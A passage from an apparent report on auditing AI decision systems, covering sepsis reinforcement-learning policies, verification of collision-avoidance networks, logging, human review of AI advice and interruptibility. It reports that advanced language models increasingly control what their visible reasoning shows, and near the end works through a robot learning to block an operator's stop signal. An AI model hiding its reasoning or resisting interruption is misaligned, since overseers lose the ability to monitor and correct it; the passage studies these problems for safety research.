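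Even with complete records, few patients may have received the treatment that the new policy recommends. The usual method is importance sampling, which the Greek border study used with one decision per traveller. It gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would have. For patient *i*, who faced *T* decisions, the weight is

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

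Here *s*ₜ is the patient's state at decision *t*, and *a*ₜ is what the doctor did. The numerator is the probability that the new policy would choose *a*ₜ, and the denominator is the probability that doctors would. The auditor then takes a weighted average of the patients' outcomes.

Suppose doctors make ten decisions for each patient, each between two treatments they choose equally often, and the new policy recommends one of the two each time. A patient's record gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if all ten treatments matched the recommendations, and zero otherwise. About one patient in 1,024 will match on all ten, so about 10 of 10,000 records will have a nonzero weight. If two of those ten patients died, the estimated death rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 56%.

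The number of usable records depends heavily on how often the doctors and the policy agree.

| Agreement at each of ten decisions | Matching records out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 |
| 70% | 282 |
| 90% | 3,487 |
| 95% | 5,987 |

In practice, many weights fall between these extremes. Researchers therefore calculate an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

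Ten equal weights give an effective sample size of 10. In a study of 100 patients, if one has a weight of 50 and the others each have a weight of 1, the formula gives 149²/2,599, or about 8.5, because that one patient carries about a third of the total weight.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, report that a test of a sepsis policy on 3,855 patients had an effective sample size of only a few dozen. They conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining what doctors already do. Matsson proposes limiting a policy to the treatments that doctors most often give to similar patients. This makes the policy easier to check but rules out good treatments that doctors rarely try.

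### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from records. Patients with sepsis often need intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Doctors vary widely in how much of each they give.

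The researchers built the policy from 17,083 intensive care admissions at one Boston hospital:

1. They summarised each patient's condition every four hours using 48 variables, such as blood pressure, age and laboratory results.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted these summaries into 750 groups of similar ones, which became the states.
3. They divided the doses of fluids and of vasopressors into five levels each, which made 25 possible actions.
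4. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
5. Dynamic programming then found the policy with the highest expected reward, where survival for 90 days earned 100 points and death cost 100.

The AI Clinician is a fixed table with one recommended action for each of 750 states. Although it learned from reward, it isn't a deep network, and an auditor could print every recommendation. The recommendations would be hard to judge, however, because each state is a cluster in 48 dimensions with no clinical name.

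Komorowski and colleagues made 500 versions of their AI policy from different samples and groupings of the data and chose the one with the highest lower bound on its estimated value. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. Using importance sampling, they estimated the policy's value at 84.5 and the value of the doctors' treatment at 56.9. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the policy's recommendations.

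A benefit this large should have raised suspicion. Without discounting, a policy with a death rate of *m* has a value of 100 − 200*m*, so a value of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 8%. Discounting lowers the value of survival, so the implied death rate is even lower. The actual hospital death rate among these patients was 16.4%. Komorowski and colleagues themselves note that efforts to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed for more than a decade.

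Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a policy of giving no drugs at all scored higher than the doctors in most of the original paper's 500 versions. They argued that importance sampling gave little weight to the patients who died despite intensive treatment, because the AI policy would have treated them differently.

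Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug score came only from patients who had received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They argued that the AI policy couldn't be benefiting from the same bias, because it recommended vasopressors more often than doctors did. This is a good answer to the charge that the policy had just learned to withhold treatment. But in giving it, they concede that the method can give a high score to a dangerous policy, so the AI policy's high score is weak evidence that it would save lives. Partly for this reason, *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) avoids statistical off-policy evaluation for sepsis.

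The reply's defence of the policy's safety is that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. Doctors had therefore usually given the recommended treatment to some patients, but 5% agreement is very little to evaluate a policy with. The average patient in the Boston data had about 14 four-hour steps. Even if doctors had a 50% chance of agreeing with the policy at each step, independent of the other steps, only about one 14-step record in 16,000 would match the policy throughout.

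Jeter and colleagues also tried to recreate the method. In one patient's record, their version recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. This result is less persuasive because they used different patients and one-hour steps, and showed only one case. Komorowski and colleagues point out that the patient's doctors had barely treated the low pressure either, so the case was probably unusual.

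The criticism of the four-hour steps is stronger. A patient's blood pressure might collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor, all within one step. The summary of that step can then show a normal pressure and a vasopressor dose, from which a policy could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is coarse and call it an initial compromise between the available data and the need to model sudden changes.

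They also acknowledge that the comparison of doses is flawed because it averages the difference between actual and recommended doses over each patient's stay. A patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little therefore counts as a perfect match. Confounding is also a problem, because the right dose may be easier to guess for patients who are already likely to survive.

The reply describes the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was far from ready to recommend doses to patients. Imperial College London's earlier publicity, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, went further, saying that the team planned a trial in British hospitals and wanted to commercialise the system.

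### Sepsis policies since 2018

Later work improved the methods but mostly relied on the same kind of evidence. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) presents AI Clinician II, which outscored the doctors and the original AI Clinician on several off-policy estimates.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) describe a more useful audit in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They defined four hazardous decisions and counted how often doctors and the AI Clinician made them. One was giving little fluid and no vasopressor to a patient with very low blood pressure, and another was giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose pressure was already high. An auditor can count such recommendations without estimating what would have happened to the patient.

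Doctors made one of the four hazardous decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 recorded points. The AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079 points, 7% fewer than the doctors, and a version retrained with a penalty for each hazard did so at 18,929, or 12% fewer. The 12% reduction is modest for a system trained specifically to avoid these hazards. Some of the doctors' decisions may have been reasonable, since those who left low blood pressure untreated often did so for patients who otherwise seemed fairly well.

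The same study provides further evidence that the value estimates mean little. The original policy scored 99.5, where 100 means that every patient survives, and no sepsis treatment could plausibly achieve a score that high.

An auditor can often catch a faulty estimate by applying the same method to the doctors' own policy and comparing the result with the recorded outcomes. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) estimate a value of 1.94 for their learned policy and 1.84 for the doctors' policy. Survival scored +1 and death scored −1, and 38.6% of the patients died, so the doctors' average should be about 0.23. The study also tested small extra rewards for improving organ function and blood sugar, but these could add at most 1.05 over seven days. The doctors' estimate is therefore too high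 with or without these rewards, and the learned policy's 0.10 advantage is almost no evidence about survival.

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower question that is easier to evaluate. They used RL to learn a rule for when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving another vasopressor, and studied 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. Lesnick, summarising the results for doctors, reports that the rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while 31% received it. When treatment matched the rule, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower after statistical adjustment.

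This study has far more patients than the early ones and involves only one main decision for each. But the rule must have differed from the doctors' decisions for at least 56% of patients, so following it would mean a large change in practice. The adjustment also depends on the records including whatever led doctors to start vasopressin.

Randomised trials have tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice, which favoured vasopressors over fluids. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, found two large trials in which starting vasopressors earlier did not improve survival. Observational studies had produced conflicting results, which the review attributes largely to differences in how ill the patients were. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* reported in November 2026 that giving vasopressin earlier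 does not lower mortality. A policy that picks the right moment for each patient could in principle do better than early treatment for everyone, but that would need its own evidence.

Tailoring treatment may help patients. Nguyen and colleagues describe ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, a trial in which doctors gave extra fluid only to patients likely to respond to it and used two blood-pressure thresholds to decide who needed vasopressors early. Patients treated this way needed organ support for less time. The policy was a short set of written rules that doctors could read and researchers could test unchanged.

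Nguyen and colleagues report that evidence for the learned policies was still mostly retrospective in 2026. *Corticosteroids in septic shock* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that no RL policy for choosing steroids in septic shock had proved useful in a prospective study. *Leashing heterogeneous sepsis with phenotype-informed decision support modeling* (Yoon and Shah, 2026) calls for prospective studies to take priority, because live records have missing tests and doctors may not follow the advice.

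### Proving that a controller obeys a rule

An auditor may be able to get a proof that a policy has a certain property if that property doesn't depend on unseen outcomes. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system obeys a stated rule for every input in a given range. Aircraft collision avoidance is the standard example.

ACAS X is a family of systems that detect nearby aircraft and advise pilots how to avoid them. Its designers divided possible encounters into a grid of positions and speeds. They assigned a large penalty to a near-collision and a small one to each alert, then used dynamic programming to produce a table of the expected penalty for each advisory at each grid point. For example, if the penalties were 10,000 for a near-collision and 1 for an alert, the system would issue an alert when doing so reduced the probability of a near-collision by more than one in 10,000.

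For ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, the table took up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) used supervised learning to train a neural network to reproduce the table's values, with its entries as labels. A later design used 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes.

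Compressing the table into a network made the policy harder to audit. A computer can check every entry in a table, but testers can't try every input to a network, which accepts any combination of distances and angles, including those between the grid points.

A solver can cover them because of how these networks calculate. Each hidden unit adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Suppose a network has one such unit and gives the score

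$$y = 5 - \max(0,\; x - 2)$$

and the rule is that *y* must stay positive whenever *x* is between 0 and 6. When *x* is at most 2, the unit outputs zero and *y* is 5. When *x* is above 2, *y* is 7 − *x*, which is never less than 1. Two short calculations have proved the rule for infinitely many inputs.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) designed a solver called Reluplex to avoid checking most of them. It searches for an input that breaks the rule by treating the network as linear equations and temporarily letting units violate the on-off condition. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and considers a unit's two cases separately only when the repairs don't succeed. If no combination allows such an input, the rule holds.

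Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove that an intruder directly ahead and approaching within a specified range always triggers an alert in the 42 networks they checked for this rule. They also found a case in which a network gave advice that the table did not support, an inconsistency already seen in simulations. Another check timed out.

Proofs like these cover single decisions, but a collision results from a series of them. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran analysed whole encounters. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to each advisory and an intruder that flies in a straight line, they found encounters in which an aircraft following the networks' advice would collide. The earlier proofs were correct, but the rules they established were not enough to prevent these collisions.

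Solvers have become much faster. Newer ones such as α,β-CROWN, which bounds the values of many units at once, settle most of the ACAS Xu checks in seconds. They can also check some image classifiers with millions of parameters, though usually only to prove that small changes to one particular image won't alter the answer. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so the worst-case time probably grows exponentially with the number of units. Complete checks of this kind are far out of reach for large language models, and a rule such as "never give harmful advice" is also hard to express as a condition on numbers.

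Medical dosing networks are often small, and some of their safety rules are easy to state, so a solver could check whether a network ever recommends the maximum vasopressor dose when blood pressure is above a set limit. Festor and colleagues counted such cases in past records. A proof that the network never does this would also cover patients unlike any in the records, but it wouldn't show that the permitted doses are good or that doctors would notice a bad one.

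### What to log when a system keeps learning

After an online learner updates itself, the auditor has to repeat the tests and any proofs, even where the law doesn't require a new approval. A saved copy of the parameters also isn't enough to reconstruct one of the learner's past decisions.

One reason is that many online learners choose partly at random in order to explore. Suppose a health app calculates a 70% probability of sending a message, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and sends the message if the number is below 0.7. An investigator who knows only that the app sent nothing can't tell whether it drew 0.83 or had a fault. To repeat the decision exactly, the investigator needs:

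- the parameters in use, or a version number that leads to a saved copy
- the inputs exactly as the algorithm received them
- the probability of each action and the random seed, which determines the random numbers
- the chosen action, and whether it reached the person
- the data used for each update, with the time each item arrived
- the version of the software

Arrival times matter because data can come in late. If a toothbrush uploads Monday's data on Wednesday, Tuesday's update ran without them. An investigator who repeats that update from the completed database will get different parameters and may wrongly conclude that the system malfunctioned.

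In *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) describe how they monitored online RL in two clinical trials. Oralytics sent messages to encourage toothbrushing, and MiWaves aimed to reduce cannabis use among young adults. The researchers sorted possible faults by severity in advance and wrote a fallback procedure for when one occurred.

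The monitoring systems caught programs that ran out of memory, databases that responded too slowly and failed connections to outside services. A review of the learning algorithm alone would have missed these ordinary software faults. The fallbacks kept participants from going without any treatment and kept incorrect data out of the analysis. In a system that learns in use, such faults can also affect later decisions through the data it learns from.

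Good logs also make off-policy evaluation easier. This method uses records of past decisions to estimate how a different policy would have performed. Auditors of the AI Clinician had to estimate how likely doctors were to choose each dose, whereas an online learner can record its own probabilities. If its designers keep the probability of each of two actions between 0.2 and 0.8, no single decision multiplies the statistical weight on a patient's record by more than 5. These weights can still become very large over a long series of decisions. Hidden reasons for choosing a treatment are no longer a problem, because the algorithm chose using only logged inputs and a random number.

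The storage needed to record a system's parameters as they change depends on how many it has. Saving a million parameters every minute for a year takes about two terabytes at four bytes each, which is affordable. A network with 100 billion parameters would need more than 100,000 terabytes, even at two bytes each. The operator can instead save occasional copies and repeat the updates between them, but the results may not match the original parameters exactly, because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time and the small rounding differences can build up.

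Once investigators can repeat a decision, they can change one input at a time and see whether the action changes. With an online learner, they can also retrain from an earlier copy without a particular batch of data and see whether that batch caused the mistake. They can run both tests even if nobody can interpret the network.

### Visible reasoning as evidence

Many large language models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act, which gives an investigator another record to read alongside the log of actions. If an agent deletes a file after writing that the file appears to be a duplicate, the text suggests a mistaken belief that the action alone would not reveal.

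A language model's written steps influence its later output, but they are an incomplete account of the calculation because the network also does a great deal of processing that never appears as text. When a nurse adds up a points score, by contrast, the points fully determine the total.

The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable record of how AI models reach their answers. The most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without it, and they have become better at controlling what it shows when asked to. The institute also found that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning, so developers have good reason to preserve it.

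An investigator should therefore treat the model's written reasoning as a claim and check it against records kept by separate software that the model can't alter. These records include the exact inputs, the commands the model ran and the files it changed. A suspicious passage in the reasoning can justify a closer look, but the absence of one is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

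## Do people catch bad recommendations?

Audits miss some faults, so hospitals and armed forces usually rely on the person who receives a recommendation to catch a bad one. People make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when one's own evidence supports a different decision. It includes acting on wrong advice and failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

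It can be hard to tell whether an accident happened because people trusted a system too much or too little. Puscas partly blames overconfidence in Aegis for the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the same case as algorithm aversion, because Aegis had correctly identified the airliner and the ship's crew rejected its output.

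An interpretable model, or an explanation of an opaque one, is supposed to reduce both mistakes by letting users judge the reasoning behind the advice. Few experiments have tested this with advice known to be wrong, and most of those used explanations of opaque systems.

### Showing people the whole model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, did test an interpretable model. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Some participants could see the weights. In the simplest version, the two weights were $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Other participants got the same predictions without seeing the weights, so any difference between the two groups' answers came from how the researchers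 presented the model.

People who saw the two-weight model were better at guessing what it would predict for a new apartment. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had an eight-input black box. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than its users.

The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms to see whether people would catch a large mistake by the model. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which is far too much for a home that small. In the first experiment, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The same happened in the second experiment, which used lower prices.

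The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price themselves before they heard about the model. It came back in the fourth experiment, except among participants who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the displayed weights distracted people from the odd apartment.

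The participants were laypeople judging house prices for a flat fee, so they had little reason to check carefully. A nurse who uses a ward score every day might do better. Still, the experiments directly tested whether making the model visible helps people catch its errors. Visibility made people worse at this in three experiments and no better in the fourth.

The researchers chose the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the weights that the model would overprice it. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. As with the pneumonia models and asthma, readability helped people who were looking for faults in advance, even though it didn't help users who were judging a single case.

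### Adding an explanation to opaque advice

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tested post-hoc explanations on 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 written sepsis cases. With each case, they saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, a dose suggested by the AI Clinician, or that suggestion with a list of the inputs that influenced it most.

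Compared with no advice, the AI's advice changed fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one. Vasopressor doses changed by the same amount with or without an explanation. Doctors spent about as long on a case with an explanation (83 seconds) as without one (79 seconds), and those who rated the explanations as useful didn't follow the explained advice more closely.

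This experiment measured influence, and nobody knew the right doses, so it can't show whether explanations help doctors catch errors. Nagendran and colleagues summarise other studies that included wrong advice. In one, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with a mistaken AI opinion on a skin problem. In a radiology study, specialists rejected poor advice much more often than non-specialists, but some specialists were still misled.

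*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* describes a more direct test, in which clinicians chose antidepressants for written cases with machine-learning recommendations to consult. Some of these recommended drugs that a panel of five experts had rated as poor choices. Explanations did not keep clinicians from being misled by the bad recommendations.

Explanations may work better when users can check them against the evidence. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports an encouraging result for chest X-rays. A radiologist can look at the spot an explanation points to, whereas a doctor who reads that "age" and "lactate" influenced a dose has nothing new to look at. Even after looking again, the radiologist must still recognise the mistake.

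### Sepsis advice in a simulated ward

In the most realistic of these experiments, 38 intensive care physicians treated a mannequin in a simulated ward with a working monitor, a paper chart, and a nurse played by a researcher (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). Each physician saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw a recommendation on a screen, and chose again. They also said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

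The researchers wrote all the recommendations, but the physicians thought they came from a real AI system that had done well on past records. Each physician received six recommendations, four safe and two unsafe. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Specialists who did not take part in the experiment checked that the scenarios were credible.

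Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 63 of 76. The study's abstract gives 92%, which also counts cases where the physician asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the advice. Asking would probably have led to the same result. Physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, because there is no agreed best dose for treating sepsis and the physicians' own first choices varied widely.

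The nurse then followed a script to argue for the unsafe advice in one scenario per physician. Two junior physicians who had decided to reject the advice changed their minds and accepted it.

Every recommendation came with four explanations: how much better the system rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted effect on the risk of death, the five most important inputs, and the most influential past cases. Because all the physicians were given these explanations, we can't tell from the experiment how many would have stopped the unsafe advice without them. Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the 38 physicians, provide some evidence about whether they used the explanations.

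*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that these physicians looked at the AI screen much more often when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) against 704. Nearly all of the increase went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance with so few people. Physicians also didn't look back at the chart or monitor significantly more often when the advice was unsafe. They seem to have recognised the unsafe doses mainly by comparing them with what they already thought was right.

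### When good advice looks like bad advice

Checking a recommended dose against one's own judgement works well if the system is meant to imitate experts. But developers use reinforcement learning for sepsis because they hope to improve on current practice, which requires the system to sometimes disagree with doctors. Festor and colleagues call the resulting problem the "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which the system's advice is better than doctors' own judgement on average but occasionally harmful, and doctors can't tell from the advice alone when it is harmful.

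Suppose such a system disagrees sharply with doctors about 100 patients. Compared with the doctors' dose, its dose does one unit of good for 60 of them and one unit of harm for the other 40. The net effect depends on which of its recommendations the doctors reject.

| What doctors stop | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| Everything | 0 |
| 83% of both good and bad advice | 3.4 |
| 83% of bad advice and 29% of good advice | 35.8 |

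Doctors who can tell which of the system's disagreements with them are good and which are bad benefit more than if they followed it blindly. If they reject whatever looks strange, they lose most of the benefit. The simulation can't show which response is more likely, because all of its extreme recommendations were bad, so a doctor could have scored highly by refusing any dose far from their own.

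Explanations may not solve this problem. Some doctors in the 2023 prescribing experiment complained that the inputs listed as important made no physiological sense. That could mean the model was faulty, but a real discovery might look implausible too. A readable policy would show the doctor which rule led to the dose, but not whether an unfamiliar rule works. A randomised trial could provide evidence of that for either kind of system. A favourable result would give doctors a reason to accept advice they disagree with, although they would still need to watch for patients unlike those in the trial.

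An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, describes a similar problem for commanders who receive strategies from "alien oracles" whose reasoning they can't fully understand. Commanders would find such evidence even harder to get, because they can't run randomised trials of wars.

### Experiments on military decisions

Most experiments on military decisions give people advice with no explanation, so they can't show whether people respond differently to interpretable and opaque models. In the largest, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. They had seven or ten seconds to look at each picture. They then received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after seeing it.

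People with middling knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. The estimated chance rose from 20% for those with the least background to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the most. It was also three or four percentage points higher in harder rounds, where more of the aircraft was hidden and people had less time. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily an error.

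Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, this time counting errors. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the researchers' model predicts that a cadet who receives wrong AI advice will switch to it 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a member of the public.

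The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

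They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure is hard to interpret because it appears to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The calculation covers about as many rounds as there were easy rounds with AI advice.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them to shoot only if they saw hostile intent. Some films carried labels imitating those of an AI object-recognition system, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions.

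Participants ignored the labels, perhaps because the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong. This protected them from wrong labels but also meant they didn't benefit from correct ones. In one set of clear films, the published estimates imply that participants decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when he carried a camera. Correct labels didn't noticeably reduce these mistakes.

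*Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, describes a larger experiment that tested a replica targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), reports in a summary, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if many civilians might be harmed. Giving participants more detail removed this difference. The researchers found no automation bias.

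This result weakens the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. But the reported measure is how often people approved AI-suggested strikes, and a higher approval rate is an improvement only if the suggestions are sound. An explanation could make people more willing to accept bad suggestions as well as good ones.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed more senior officers, those at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, about what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. The survey covers their attitudes, so it can't show how many wrong recommendations they would catch.

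### Workload and rare errors

A reviewer's workload can matter as much as their skill. Suppose a careful check takes two minutes and catches 90% of wrong recommendations, while a glance takes ten seconds and catches 20%. The reviewer has one hour, must at least glance at every case, and uses any spare time to check randomly chosen cases carefully.

| Recommendations in the hour | Careful checks | Chance of catching a wrong one |
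|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 90% |
| 50 | 28 | 59% |
| 100 | 23 | 36% |
| 200 | 14 | 25% |

These rates are invented, but any reviewer with a fixed amount of time faces the same tradeoff. A readable model helps if it makes the careful check faster, but it makes the problem worse if reading it takes longer than looking at the patient.

A low error rate also makes errors harder to catch. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, careful reviewers find errors often enough to keep checking. If the rate is one in a thousand, a reviewer who handles 20 recommendations a day will see a wrong one about every 50 days and may never learn what one looks like. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

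A more accurate system can be safer even if its users catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one system makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and its users catch 80% of them, so 20 get through. A better system makes only 10 errors, but its users have become less careful and catch 25%, so 7 or 8 get through. The better system makes 90% fewer errors, but the number that get through falls by only about 60%.

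The rarity of errors can also discourage people from objecting. In the intensive care simulation, a third of the recommendations were unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe and physicians behaved in the same way, they would stop about 8 unsafe recommendations and about 287 safe ones in every 1,000. Only one refusal in 36 would prevent an unsafe dose, so physicians would probably object less often.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people tell two kinds of case apart, gives a rough idea of the cost. It measures a person's ability to tell them apart as

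$$d' = z(\text{share of unsafe advice stopped}) - z(\text{share of safe advice stopped})$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the simulation, *d′* is *z*(0.83) − *z*(0.29), or about 1.5. If physicians with the same ability became less suspicious and stopped only 5% of safe advice, the model predicts that they would stop about 44% of unsafe advice instead of 83%. They would know just as much medicine as before, but would need stronger evidence before they objected.

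### Training, time and the interface

Training, time and interface design may matter more than the type of model, and the apartment experiments give this some support. A one-line warning removed the visible model's disadvantage, and no difference appeared when people made their own estimates first. In the West Point experiment, cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when they heard that the source of the advice had been extensively tested.

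The intensive care simulation suggests that access to colleagues helps as well. Physicians asked for a second opinion in 57% of cases after unsafe advice and in 36% after safe advice. Junior physicians asked much more often than senior ones. A hospital can offer second opinions whether the advice comes from a points score or a deep network, but they take a senior doctor's time, and there may be nobody to ask at night.

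The effect of training is harder to establish because people weren't randomly assigned to West Point, so the cadets may have differed from the public before they arrived. The effect of time is also hard to isolate, because the harder aircraft rounds had different pictures as well as a different time limit. None of these experiments gave professionals the same wrong advice from a readable model and an opaque one while varying their training or time, as a fair comparison would require.

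The type of model can also affect whether an interface can warn users about unusual cases, because the software must first recognise them. The designers of a short points score can often list the combinations of inputs it handles badly, as the researchers did with bathrooms. For a deep network, designers would probably need a second model to detect unfamiliar inputs, and that model could miss some too.

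Better conditions reduce errors but don't eliminate them. The physicians in the simulation failed to stop 13 of the 76 unsafe doses, even though they chose their own doses before seeing the advice, had as much time as they wanted, and could ask for senior help. The unsafe doses were also extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have made them easier to catch. Staff facing subtler errors on a busy ward would probably do worse, so a hospital shouldn't rely on them to catch a dose that the software could have blocked.

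## How can people keep control of a system that acts and keeps learning?

When a nurse stops an infusion pump with a fixed control policy, or a software limit blocks its dose, the intervention changes one action and leaves the policy as it was. If the pump keeps learning during use, the intervention also enters the data it learns from and can therefore change how the pump behaves later, possibly in a way nobody intended.

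### Why an override is also feedback

Suppose a warehouse robot can work outdoors or indoors. It gets 10 points for finishing an outdoor trip and always gets 6 for indoor work. It rains on half of the outdoor trips, and the operator then stops the robot halfway, so it gets 0. The developer gave outdoor work the higher reward because it matters more, and the operator doesn't mind stepping in when it rains.

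Two standard RL algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, respond differently to these interruptions. Both keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move one entry part of the way towards a target:

$$\text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\,Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s', b)$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state and *a*′ is the action the robot takes there. Sarsa uses that action, while Q-learning uses the best action available.

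Halfway along the outdoor route, continuing has a value of 10 and stopping 0. With γ = 1 and no reward for setting out, Sarsa's target for setting out is 10 on dry trips and 0 on wet ones. The value of setting out settles around 5, so the robot gives up outdoor work. Q-learning always uses the larger of the two values as its target, so the value stays at 10 and the robot keeps going out.

A robot that stays indoors is only a nuisance. But if the robot can block the stop signal for a 1-point penalty, an outdoor trip with the signal blocked is worth 9 points. Sarsa will learn to block the signal once the robot has tried this a few times, even without any information about the signal's purpose.

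Q-learning's advantage depends on how the software records an interruption. In this example, it records the robot's action as "stop". If it recorded "continue" followed by no reward, the value of continuing would fall to 5, and Q-learning would abandon the outdoor route too.

### Safely interruptible agents

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses the same example with the rewards divided by ten. It treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy with another, such as "stop moving". An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Such an agent does not learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

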